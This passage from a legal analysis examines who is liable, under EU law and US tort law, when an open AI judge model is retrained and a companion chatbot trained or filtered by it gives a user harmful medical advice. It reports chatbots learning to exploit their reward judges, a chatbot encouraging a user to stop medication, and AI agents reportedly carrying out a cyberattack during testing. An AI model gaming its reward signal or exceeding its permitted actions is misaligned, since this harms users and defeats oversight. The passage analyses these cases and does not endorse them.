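A combination of systems can also cause harm when nobody has substantially modified any of them. Schnurr describes a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the scores to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. A planned update changes what the first system's scores mean, and the second may become less reliable without being changed itself. The companion company created a similar problem when it replaced J with J2 and kept J's cut-off. The law firm Arthur Cox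 reports that the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification cover interconnected systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. That would help classify such a combination, but someone would still have to decide which firm is accountable for it.

### Postponed dates and missing guidance

The EU has postponed the high-risk rules, which gives modifiers time to prepare. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the start date for systems with a listed purpose from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices, the duties begin on 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Hiring is a listed purpose, so the employer in the earlier example could retrain its judge until 2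 December 2027 without taking on enforceable high-risk duties.

The Commission plans separate guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the value chain. In June 2026, Schnurr described both as still forthcoming. The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification were open for comment until 23 July. The law firm Osborne Clarke expects them to classify more AI systems in regulated products as high-risk than businesses had assumed (*European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification*, 2026).

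### What the supplier of a judge owes

In the hiring example, the laboratory supplies only a component. Article 25 requires a component supplier and the provider of the high-risk system to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The AI Act Service Desk text exempts anyone who offers a component to the public under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

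The laboratory is therefore probably exempt from the written-agreement requirement if J is a scalar judge under Apache 2.0. If J is a general-purpose generative judge, however, the laboratory needs a written agreement with every provider that uses it in a high-risk system, including providers that downloaded J without telling anyone. The requirement seems to be designed for suppliers that know who their customers are.

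The laboratory might try to avoid this duty by stating on J's model card that nobody may use J in a high-risk system. Schnurr finds it unclear whether such a statement would work. The Act lets a system's first provider use such a statement to avoid the duty to help a new provider, but it has no matching exception for component suppliers. It also doesn't clearly require a modifier to tell the original provider about a modification. Providers of high-risk systems must register them in an EU database, so the laboratory might learn about the modification there, but otherwise it could owe help to a firm it doesn't know about.

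### Other ways to regulate modifiers

The EU could reach more modifiers if it were willing to accept the costs. Williams and colleagues compare three approaches for general AI models, which governments could also combine. The examples in this table apply them to the running case:

| Approach | Example | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate modifiers | The company must register J2, document its changes and test the result | Small firms bear the heaviest burden, regulators have very many firms to supervise, and modifiers may know too little about the original model to find the risks |
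| Regulate original providers | The laboratory must test how retraining affects J and state which changes are safe | Regulators can't act directly against a careless modifier, providers may forbid useful changes, and no provider can predict every modification |
| Issue guidance or clarify tort law | The government advises modifiers to rerun safety tests | Firms may ignore the advice, and injured people may struggle to prove carelessness and causation |

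The second approach is weaker for published judges because, once someone has downloaded J, the laboratory can't monitor them or cut them off. Williams and colleagues accept that many of the measures they list for original providers are impractical for open models.

Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance as a minimum. They would add duties for original providers whenever governments regulate those firms, and would regulate modifiers directly only if enough harm occurred despite these measures. They report that verified cases of harm from modified models are surprisingly scarce, possibly because it is hard to prove that the modification was the cause. That scarcity is a good reason to avoid heavy regulation now, but waiting for proven cases could mean overlooking injuries like the woman's. Her family knows only about J, so her injury might never be counted as harm from a modified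 judge.

For the modifiers that governments might eventually regulate, Williams and colleagues sketch a test that doesn't depend mainly on compute. The original model must already be subject to regulation. The modifier must also have significantly altered its safeguards, intentionally or knowingly, or have some other reason to believe that the change could create an unacceptable risk. Such a modifier would have to register, then show either that the risk is still acceptable or that new safeguards control it. (The article also draws on aviation and drug regulation, where larger changes get closer review.)

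This test would catch a firm that deliberately strips out a judge's safety training, however little retraining that takes. The companion company would probably still fall outside it, because J might not be regulated and the company thought it was changing only J's tone. An explicit warning from the laboratory could change the second point, since Williams and colleagues suggest treating such warnings as a sign that the risk may be unacceptable. Without a warning, the company would be better off not testing J2, because a bad result would give it the knowledge that brings it under the rules. A duty to rerun the original provider's safety tests after any retraining would remove the advantage of not testing.

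## Strict liability under the EU Product Liability Directive

Under strict liability, a company gains much less by not testing its judge, because what it knew hardly matters. An injured person has to show that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies this rule to software, including AI systems, whether or not the firm behind it is a provider under the AI Act.

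The directive covers products that reach the EU market from 9 December 2026, one day earlier than its original text said (European Union, *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, 2026). Member states must write it into national law by the same date, and many are late. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith from less than four months before the deadline, lists three states that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Germany has since passed and published its law, but that Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December. Where a state is late, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private firm, though courts must interpret existing national law in line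 with it as far as they can.

Products put on the market before the new rules apply stay under a 1985 directive, and lawyers disputed whether that directive covered software. OpenAI and the Qwen Team released gpt-oss-safeguard and Qwen3Guard in 2025, so the old rules probably still govern those judges as released. A modified version can fall under the new rules, because a substantially modified product counts as a new one. In the running case, J, J2 and the chatbot all appeared after the new rules began.

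### Which losses count

The woman can claim for personal injury, including medical costs and lost income. National law determines whether she can also claim for pain and suffering. Medically recognised psychological harm counts as injury, which matters for a product that people use for comfort. The directive also covers property damage and the loss of private data.

The directive does not cover discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial loss on their own. Job applicants unfairly rejected by an employer's retrained judge would therefore need to rely on other law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European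 Parliament called for a new liability law. The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. But the AI Act gives injured people no right to compensation, so it doesn't help the applicants much.

### Whether the chatbot was defective

The company is the chatbot's manufacturer because it developed the chatbot and sells it under its own name. Software counts as a product even if customers only use it online. However, the directive's recitals, which explain its rules, exclude information, such as the content of an e-book. The company could argue that the woman's injury came from advice, which is information.

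It would have some support from *VI v KRONE* (2021), in which the EU's Court of Justice applied the old directive to a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The woman could answer that a newspaper only carries what a columnist wrote, whereas the company's software produced the reply itself. No court has settled the point, but her argument seems stronger, because the new directive's recitals include AI systems in the software that can cause damage when it runs, and a chatbot can do little except produce text.

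A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider how people will foreseeably use it, what its intended users need and how the maker presents it. Customers who talk to a companion every evening will foreseeably mention their health, and the claim "97% of replies rated safe" encourages them to trust its answers. A disclaimer in small print wouldn't be enough, because warnings alone can't make a defective product safe.

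The company would say that nobody expects perfect medical advice from a companion, and that one bad reply doesn't make a product defective. It is unclear how many would. In MLex's *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU*, the Swansea professor Andrew Tettenborn asks what safety people can expect from a program that learns by itself, and points out that defects are hard enough to prove in ordinary products. In the earlier worked example with β at 1, the chatbot gave the harmful reply 29% of the time, compared with 5% if the company had trained it on J. Although a court can't call a product defective solely because a better one exists, the comparison would show that the failure was frequent and that the company could have avoided it.

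The woman can also argue that the filter failed to serve its purpose. If a product is meant to prevent damage, as a smoke alarm is, courts must consider any failure to do so. J2 scored the harmful reply above the doctor reply and let it through.

Manufacturers have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time, though Finland excludes this defence, according to Reed Smith. The defence would fail here, because a test on 50 pairs of medical replies would have exposed the problem. The company would do better to argue that the woman was partly at fault for stopping her medicine without asking a doctor. A court may reduce her compensation for that, though it might hesitate to blame her for following the encouragement that made the chatbot defective.

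### Getting the evidence

The family knows only about J, so it first has to find out that J2 exists. If it sues the company and presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as the conversation and the hospital records, the court must order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it holds. The law firm Freshfields warns that such orders could cover source code, algorithms, and training and validation data. Here, that could include J2's weights, the 20,000 comparisons and the stored score for the reply. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can restrict who sees trade secrets.

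A court can also require the company to compile its evidence into new, understandable documents. It is less clear whether a court could make the company run new tests, such as scoring the 1,000 medical pairs, but an expert with access to J2's weights could run them. The company can also ask the court to make the family disclose relevant evidence, such as the woman's medical records. The directive's disclosure rules cover only the two sides of the case, so if the family did not sue the laboratory, it would need national rules to obtain any unpublished tests of how J behaves after retraining.

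The court presumes that the chatbot was defective if the company fails to disclose what the court orders it to, if the chatbot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned. The AI Act is the natural source of such safety rules, but its most relevant requirements don't apply here because the chatbot isn't a high-risk system.

Another presumption helps the family more. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the family only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely. The European Union gives machine learning as an example of this complexity, and a claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", and that courts may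 have to decide whether the directive allows this.

Causation may be the hardest to prove, because the woman already wanted to stop her medicine when she wrote to the chatbot. The company could claim that she would have stopped whatever the chatbot replied. But if the family proves the defect and the injury is typical of that defect, the court presumes causation. Illness after stopping a medicine is a typical result of encouraging people to stop.

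### Whether a free judge is exempt

The family could also consider suing the laboratory, perhaps because the company has no money. The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects, and the developer is not. If a university had published J under Apache 2.0 and the company had used it unchanged, the company alone would be liable for J's mistakes.

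The exemption is for open-source software, which the recitals describe as software with openly shared source code that people can freely use, modify and redistribute, so being free of charge is not enough. ShieldGemma probably doesn't fit this description because Google bans certain uses, and the guardrail clause in NVIDIA's October 2025 licence probably disqualifies software released under it. Apache 2.0 grants the necessary freedoms, but it is unclear what "source code" means for a judge. A comparison of EU laws on the Commission's site Interoperable Europe includes a separate definition for AI models that refers to public weights and information on the model's architecture and use, but the Product Liability Directive has no such wording. A laboratory that published J's weights but kept its training code and comparisons secret might therefore not qualify.

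It is harder to decide whether the supply is commercial when the original provider sells something else. NVIDIA, for example, gives away judges and sells the chips that many AI models run on. Such a firm could argue that it charges nothing for the judge, that people can run it on a competitor's hardware, and that posting software on an open repository isn't in itself a commercial supply. The exemption also exists to protect research and innovation, which free judges support.

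The directive's definition of commercial supply includes products that a firm gives away. The recitals give the example of a sponsoring campaign, where the free product serves a business purpose. A free AI judge can also serve one, by attracting developers to a chip maker's hardware or giving a cloud company's customers something to run on rented servers. Januschewsky, who works in communications and is about to test a first app with outside users, thinks that for free tools on a company's website, the business context probably matters more than the fact that they are free.

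A judge that a firm promotes alongside its paid products is therefore probably not exempt. The firm has a better case for exemption if its researchers released the judge with a scientific paper and nothing in the release promoted the firm's products. Courts have not yet decided which of these releases are exempt.

The exemption could also discourage a laboratory from collecting email addresses to warn users about retraining. Supplying software in exchange for personal data counts as commercial unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. A court might decide that warnings about retraining don't improve "security", and the laboratory could then lose its exemption.

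### A judge as part of the chatbot

The company is liable for the whole chatbot, including any defective component it built in, so its liability doesn't depend on whether J2 is a component. Whether a judge is a component matters when another firm made it. It would matter, for example, if the company had used J without retraining it, the laboratory was not exempt, and J had wrongly preferred the harmful reply.

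J would plausibly be a component if the company used it as a live filter, because every reply would have to pass through it before a customer saw it. The directive defines a component as any item, "whether tangible or intangible", that is integrated into or inter-connected with a product. The filter could still qualify if it ran on a separate server. Cleary Gottlieb's *EU Product Liability Reform* emphasises that the new rules cover inter-connected products as well as integrated ones. The laboratory would then be liable alongside the company if J was defective and made the chatbot defective. Freshfields draws the same conclusion for AI components generally. The laboratory would not be liable if the fault lay in the chatbot's design, for example because the company had set the cut-off far too low.

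(This assumes that a file of weights is software. The laboratory could call the weights mere information, but they determine what the program does when it runs, so a court would probably treat them as software.)

A judge that the company used only in training never reaches the customer. The directive defines a "related service" as a digital service whose absence would stop the product from performing one of its functions. The company could delete the judge before launch and the chatbot would work the same, so the judge is very unlikely to be a related service. Even if the company retrained the chatbot every week on the judge's scores, customers would receive the updated chatbot, not the judge.

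There is a better argument that it is a component. Components include raw materials, which manufacturing can change beyond recognition, and training builds the judge's preferences into the chatbot's weights. The earlier formula for the ideal policy model can be rearranged to recover them:

r(b) − r(a) = β × [log(π*(b) / π*(a)) − log(π_ref(b) / π_ref(a))]

With β at 1, ideal training on J2's scores raises the odds of the reassuring reply *b* against the doctor reply *a* from 0.25 to 0.41. The natural logarithm of the odds rises by 0.5, which is how many points higher J2 scored the reassuring reply. Someone with the chatbot from before and after training could therefore work out J2's preferences without seeing J2, so in that sense the judge's values are part of the product even though its weights are not included.

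The opposing argument starts from the ordinary meaning of "integrated". A factory may use a gauge to decide which parts to accept, and the gauge affects every product without becoming part of any of them. Similarly, the judge supplies the chatbot's training with scores, which look more like information than software. Reasoning from the formula would also make human raters components, which nobody would call them, because their preferences could leave the same trace in the chatbot if they scored the replies instead.

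A judge used only in training seems to be neither a component nor a related service. But this may not protect its maker, because the judge is itself a product, and the directive gives a claim to anyone injured by a defective product. The recitals refer to "any manufacturer involved in the production process" whose product or component is defective. If a faulty machine leaves metal in a bakery's bread, an injured customer could try to sue the machine's maker, even though the machine isn't part of the bread.

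The family would still have to show that J was defective as a training tool and that this defect caused the reply. Liu and colleagues found that chat models learned to exploit score-only judges of every size they tested, so the laboratory could argue that nobody is entitled to expect a judge that is safe to train against indefinitely. That defence would be weaker if J had ranked the harmful reply higher from the start. No court has ruled on any of these arguments about judges used in training.

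### What changes when the company retrains J

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside its manufacturer's control, then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as the manufacturer of the modified product. Where product safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

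J2 probably meets both. Its accuracy on the medical pairs fell from 92% to 74%, which changed its performance and increased the risk. Unlike the AI Act's one-third test, this test doesn't depend on computing power, so the small scale of the retraining doesn't help the company. Its best argument would be that the laboratory had already foreseen retraining for tone in its risk assessment.

The legal scholars Hacker and Holweg propose a more specific test for AI in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, distinguishing substantial from insubstantial changes to general-purpose models. According to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), they class minor fine-tuning and new system prompts as insubstantial, and heavier fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback as substantial. Training the chatbot on J2's scores is a substantial change under this test. Retraining J could be either,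 depending on how much a court thought the 20,000 comparisons had changed it.

A manufacturer normally escapes liability if it proves that the defect probably arose after it placed the product on the market. It loses this defence if the defect is due to a substantial modification within its control, which includes modifications that it "authorises or consents to". The Apache 2.0 licence authorises anyone to modify J, so the directive, read literally, might make a commercial laboratory liable for defects that strangers introduce by retraining it.

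A narrower reading seems better, though this is another question for the courts. According to the recitals, a manufacturer doesn't consent to someone connecting a component merely by making the connection technically possible or by not prohibiting it. Granting a licence goes further than that, but it doesn't show that the laboratory approved of any particular change, or even knew of it.

Under the directive, a person who is liable only because they substantially modified a product can avoid liability by proving that the defect relates to a part the modification did not affect. But retraining can adjust all of a judge's weights, so a court would have to decide whether a "part" of a judge can mean a group of verdicts, such as the 60 medical failures that J2 shared with J. Even if the court accepted that reading, the companion company would still be liable as the manufacturer of the chatbot.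 The defence would be more useful to a firm that retrained J and sold the result to others.

### Who would be liable in the running case

The most likely results for the woman's injury are as follows, assuming that the laboratory is not exempt:

| Use of J2 | The company | The laboratory | The maker of J's base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the chatbot | Liable as the chatbot's manufacturer | Probably not liable, because J preferred the doctor reply | Probably not liable |
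| Filtering replies | Liable as the manufacturer of the chatbot and of J2 | Probably not liable, because J would have blocked the reply | Probably not liable |
| Producing the advertised score | No separate liability, but the claim raises the safety that customers can expect | Not liable, since it did not authorise the use of J's name | Not liable |

If the woman's exchange had been one of the 60 failures that J2 shared with J, J would have contributed a defect of its own to the filter, and the laboratory could be liable together with the company. The base model's maker might be liable as well if the failure was one of the 40 that began in its model, though it could also claim the open-source exemption.

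The family could also argue that J was defective because light retraining spoiled its medical verdicts. Courts consider foreseeable use, and the laboratory published J for others to modify. The argument would be plausible if the same retraining did much less damage to similar judges. If it damaged them just as much, it would be hard to say that the public was entitled to expect more from J.

### Who finally pays

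When several firms are liable for the same damage, the injured person can recover the full amount from any of them. Suppose a court awards a woman €1 million against both the laboratory that released a model and the company that retrained it, and the company is bankrupt. The laboratory would owe her the whole sum, even if it was responsible for only a small part of the harm. It could not reduce that sum by blaming the company's retraining, because a third party's act doesn't reduce what a liable firm owes the injured person.

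The laboratory could then seek repayment from the company under national law, or under an indemnity if J's licence had one, but a claim against a bankrupt firm may be worth nothing. Under the directive, a firm that builds a micro or small enterprise's software into a product can agree not to seek repayment from that enterprise. It isn't clear that the general "as is" disclaimer in an open-source licence would count as such an agreement.

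Contracts can't reduce what the woman herself receives, so a clause in the chatbot's terms of service excluding liability for injury has no effect on her claim under the directive. Member states can't cap the amount either. If the company is outside the EU, she can also sue its importer or authorised representative, but a chatbot that people reach directly over the internet may have neither.

She has three years to sue, starting when she knew or should have known of the damage, the defect and the identity of the liable firm. If a separate firm had made J2 and stayed unnamed, the three years for suing that firm would not start until she could reasonably have identified it. Her right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product reached the market, even if she has not found out who retrained the judge.

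## Negligence and product liability in the United States

If the woman lived in the United States, state law would govern most of her claims, and she could not count on strict liability. She could sue for negligence, but would have to prove that a firm failed to take reasonable care. She could also bring product liability claims for a defective design or a missing warning, but only if the court treated the software as a product. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School writes that ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. No state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service.

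No US court has decided a case about a retrained AI judge. The closest precedents involve factory machines, farm equipment and chatbots, so any view of how a court would treat J2 is a prediction.

### What the woman would have to prove

A negligence claim requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and an injury that the breach caused. A firm whose activity creates a foreseeable risk of physical injury generally owes the duty, even to strangers. Courts recognise this duty much more narrowly for lost money or emotional distress. In Ramakrishnan's example, a consumer defrauded by a carelessly built AI sales agent would have no negligence claim against the developer under current law. The woman was hospitalised, so this limit does not affect her, but a customer whom the chatbot only distressed might recover nothing.

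To decide whether a firm was careless, courts often weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it would have prevented. Judge Learned Hand put this as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of injury without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose 100 of the company's customers a year ask about stopping a medicine they need, and the chatbot gives 29 of them the harmful reply, as in the earlier example with β at 1. If one in ten of those 29 goes to hospital, at a loss of $50,000 each, the expected loss is $145,000 a year. Having the original J check every reply about health would have blocked the harmful one, and might cost $10,000. On these invented figures, the company was plainly careless.

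The comparison is harder to make for the laboratory. Adding a warning to J's model card takes almost no effort, but it prevents an injury only if the company would have read it and acted on it. To be liable for negligence, the laboratory must also have known of the danger or been careless in not knowing.

For a design defect, some courts consider whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Others weigh the design's risks against its benefits, and usually want the injured person to identify a safer design that was feasible. California uses both tests. A failure-to-warn claim concerns a foreseeable risk that a reasonable warning would have reduced. If different firms had retrained the judge and run the chatbot, she would have to show the following:

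| Claim | Original provider | Modifier | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | It knew or should have known that light retraining spoils medical verdicts, and its careless release or silence contributed to the injury | It retrained the judge without a reasonable check of its other verdicts | It launched the chatbot without reasonable tests or safeguards |
| Design defect | J is a product, it was already defective when the laboratory released it, and the defect caused the injury | J2 is a product that the modifier supplied, and the retraining made it unsafe | The chatbot is a product, and its design was unsafe, for example because it lacked the original J as a filter |
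| Failure to warn | It gave no adequate warning about retraining, and the modifier would have heeded one | It did not tell the deployer that it had left J2's medical verdicts untested | It did not warn customers about medical advice, and she would have acted differently if it had |

In the running case, the company is both modifier and deployer, so the last two columns apply to it. The plaintiff would also have to persuade a jury that she would probably have kept taking her medicine if the chatbot had not encouraged her to stop.

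Her lawyers would have one advantage over their European counterparts, because either side in a US lawsuit can demand relevant documents from outsiders as well as from its opponent. The family could therefore sue only the company, learn about J2, and then subpoena the laboratory's unpublished tests of how J behaves after retraining.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

The best-known ruling on this came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind the companion app Character.AI, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed the product liability claims to proceed insofar as they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*, the court reasoned that the alleged design defects had made the harmful conversations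 possible. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that the court dismissed only a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

The defendants also argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. The judge was "not prepared to hold" that a language model's output is speech. The free-speech organisation FIRE criticises that part of the ruling as cursory on its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*.

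The woman should therefore focus on the company's design choices, such as rewarding warmth, keeping J's cut-off and skipping the medical test. If she challenged only the words of the reply, the company could more easily argue that the case is about speech.

*Garcia* is a weak precedent, though. The court had to assume the allegations were true, and its order doesn't bind other courts. The case settled in January 2026, along with four related cases, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

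Ramakrishnan lists many later complaints, including *Raine v. OpenAI* from August 2025 and seven more suits filed against OpenAI on a single day that November. *First County Bank v. OpenAI Foundation*, from December 2025, may be the most similar to the running case. The plaintiff alleges that a chatbot validated a man's delusion that his mother was plotting against him, and that he then killed her. As in the running case, the alleged fault is that the chatbot agreed with someone it should have challenged. These allegations don't establish what a court will accept.

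California's suit against OpenAI won't settle whether AI is a product, because it relies on public nuisance and unfair competition law. The state sued in November 2026 over a cyberattack by OpenAI's agents on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. It also accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards. California could use the same unfair competition law against the companion company for claiming that J had rated 97% of replies safe, when J had rated none. That could bring penalties and a court order, but it would not compensate the woman for her injury.

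*Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a case about hiring, involved work closer to that of an AI judge. A federal court in California allowed a discrimination claim that a vendor of AI for screening job applicants had acted as the employer's agent (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026, *Law at the Speed of AI*). The ruling would be of little use against a laboratory that only publishes weights, because the claim was for discrimination and the vendor supplied a service to employers.

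### When the supplier of a component is liable

The family might also argue that J was a defective component of the chatbot. Most courts that have considered components follow a rule now found in section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of US law that courts can choose to adopt. A business that sells or distributes a component is liable for harm from the finished product if either of these is true:

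- the component was itself defective, and that defect caused the harm;
- the supplier substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

The Tennessee Supreme Court adopted this rule in *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001). Davis worked on a line of metal presses at a microwave oven factory. Each press had a light curtain, which stopped the line if anything broke its beam. The line's layout put a robot in one press's beam, so the factory could run the line only with that curtain off. Davis reached in to remove scrap, a colleague restarted the line, and the press crushed Davis's hand. Komatsu had made the presses, but another firm had drawn the layout to the factory's specifications. A federal trial court ruled for Komatsu, and a federal appeals court then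 asked the Tennessee court to explain the state's law on components.

The laboratory could compare itself to Komatsu, because J also came with a working protection that another firm's design disabled. The reason for the rule also applies, because suppliers liable for every product containing their parts would need to scrutinise designs in which they had no role.

The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1208. Component Parts Rule* (2025), a standard jury instruction, puts the burden on the injured person to prove one of the two exceptions. Its notes quote a case that considers whether the component is inherently dangerous, how much someone altered it before integration, whether the supplier helped design the product, and whether the product's maker could have discovered the hazard. All of these favour a laboratory that only publishes J. The position changes if the laboratory also helps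 the company:

| What the laboratory does | Likely result under section 5 |
|---|---|
| Publishes J with a model card and a recommended cut-off | It did not substantially participate |
| Answers the company's technical questions about retraining | Probably the same, because advice about a component is not enough by itself |
| Helps choose the comparisons, fit J2 into the chatbot and set the filter's cut-off | It probably did substantially participate |
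| Retrains J to the company's specifications and delivers J2 | It did not participate merely by filling the order, but it would be liable if J2 was itself defective |

The last row matters for firms that sell retraining as a service. A laboratory that only followed the customer's instructions might avoid liability under the rule on participation, but it would still have made the defective component.

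*Garcia* suggests that a court might find participation fairly easily early in a case. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, lists the allegations that kept Google in the case as a possible component manufacturer. Garcia alleged that Google had originally built the underlying model, helped integrate its models into the app and given the startup access to its cloud computing. The judge called this a "considerable level of involvement". Cloud access alone looks more like a technical service, so a laboratory that only rented computers to the company for retraining J should be in a better position than Google was.

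Section 5 fits some uses of a judge badly. A judge that scores replies only during training resembles a press that shapes parts for an oven. Komatsu's press was a component of the production line, not of the ovens. The family would probably do better to claim that such a judge was defective or carelessly released as a training tool. The rule also does not protect a supplier whose product, used as intended, causes injury on its own. If a crisis line used J unchanged to decide which messages a human should read, J might count as the finished product.

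According to Ramakrishnan, many open-source releases also fall outside product liability because the developer makes no commercial sale or distribution. As under the EU's directive, a university would have a better argument for this exclusion than a chip maker that gave J away to promote its hardware. Negligence law could still apply to both.

### When retraining is a defence

Suppose J had a defect when the laboratory released it, such as a tendency to lose its medical judgement after light retraining. The laboratory could argue that the company's retraining was a substantial modification and therefore the real cause of the harm. Whether this argument would succeed depends heavily on which state's law applies.

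In California, a firm using this defence must prove that the modification was "so highly extraordinary" that it could not reasonably have foreseen it, according to an instruction in CLM's *California Product Liability Resources*. The laboratory would almost certainly fail, since it published J for others to adapt. But the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1207A. Strict Liability* lets a jury consider a later modification when dividing fault, so the retraining could still reduce the laboratory's share.

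New York law is more favorable to manufacturers. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), the state's highest court held that a manufacturer is not liable for a product's design when someone else later destroys a key safety feature, even if that was foreseeable. The same court held in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998) that the manufacturer may still have a duty to warn about such changes. A New York laboratory could therefore defeat a design claim but still be held liable for failing to warn about retraining.

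Even in New York, the defence has limits when the safety feature doesn't last. In *Hoover v New Holland N. Am., Inc* (2014), the New York Court of Appeals ruled against the distributor and the seller of a post-hole digger, even though its owner had removed a plastic safety shield. Years of use had damaged the shield beyond repair, and after its removal the machine caught Jessica Bowers and severely injured her. The family could compare J's medical judgement to the shield if they could prove that this judgement had deteriorated under the ordinary adaptation for which the laboratory had published J. But the comparison is far from exact, because the company could have kept using the original J.

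The wording of a licence may matter in North Carolina. Under the North Carolina Pattern Jury Instructions' *Products Liability* (1999), jurors decide whether someone altered the product without the manufacturer's "express consent". Apache 2.0 expressly permits modification, so a laboratory that uses a permissive licence could lose the alteration defence unless the court required consent to the particular change.

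### What California's AB 316 rules out

California also bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the alleged harm autonomously. The rule comes from a 2025 statute, AB 316, now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code. J probably meets the statute's definition of AI, because it infers a score from text and that score can influence what a chatbot does. The statute could therefore cover both the laboratory and the company.

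AB 316 leaves open most of the arguments that matter in the running case, and it doesn't make anyone liable. A defendant can still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. The laboratory could show that J would have blocked the reply, and the company could argue that the laboratory should have warned it.

These arguments may be hard to tell apart when a chatbot learns to exploit its judge. The company can't excuse itself by saying that the chatbot developed the behaviour on its own. It could argue that the behaviour was unforeseeable, but that argument would be weak for anyone who trained a chatbot on J2 after Liu and colleagues published their results on reward hacking.

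### Who would be liable in the running case

The company would very probably be liable for negligence, because it could have foreseen the danger and a cheap test would have exposed it. A design defect claim would also be plausible in a court that followed *Garcia*. In most states, as in the EU, a court could reduce the plaintiff's award if it found her partly at fault.

The laboratory would probably not be liable if it only published J, because J scored the doctor reply higher and the laboratory took no part in designing the chatbot. That could change if the laboratory's own tests had shown that light retraining spoils J's medical verdicts and it had said nothing. A jury could then find that it negligently failed to warn the company, whose customers were the people at risk. The family would still have to show that the company would have heeded a warning, although some states presume this.

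A false assurance would be worse for the laboratory than saying nothing. The lawyer Ashley Pusey (2025) warns open-source developers in *What you ship might sue you* that claims such as "AI-safe" might create express warranties. The woman never read J's card, so a warranty to the company might not help her. But under section 311 of the older *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a firm that carelessly gives someone false information can be liable for physical harm to other people it should expect the mistake to endanger. The laboratory had never tested whether people can safely retrain J for tone, so a statement that they can would fit that description well.

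Certifying a product can also create liability. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a shopper slipped in new shoes that had a magazine's seal of approval. A California appeals court let her sue the magazine's publisher for negligent misrepresentation, but not under strict liability. The laboratory could have faced a similar claim if it had graded the chatbot itself and let the company advertise the result, but it did neither.

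The maker of J's base model is the least likely of the three to be liable, because any preference for the harmful reply had been corrected in J before the company retrained it.

Even a small share of fault could be expensive for the laboratory. Suppose a California jury in a negligence case awards $600,000 for medical bills and lost income and $400,000 for pain and suffering, and finds the laboratory 10% at fault. California makes each negligent defendant liable for all of the economic loss but only its own share of the rest. If the company can't pay, the laboratory could owe $640,000. In many other states it would owe only its 10%, or $100,000. A chatbot company might well be unable to pay. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that its chief executive partly blamed legal and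 regulatory problems.

### Whether liability should be strict

Some lawyers want US courts or legislatures to drop the requirement to prove carelessness. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, Duke law professor Keith Porcaro (2026) proposes using an existing doctrine for activities, such as blasting with dynamite, that remain seriously risky however careful people are. Anyone who carries on such an activity is generally liable for the harm it causes. Juries would not have to decide what reasonable care means in cutting-edge AI research, and companies would have a stronger reason to develop better safeguards. Porcaro was writing about AI agents that break into computer systems, and he concedes that courts have traditionally applied the doctrine to risks of physical harm.

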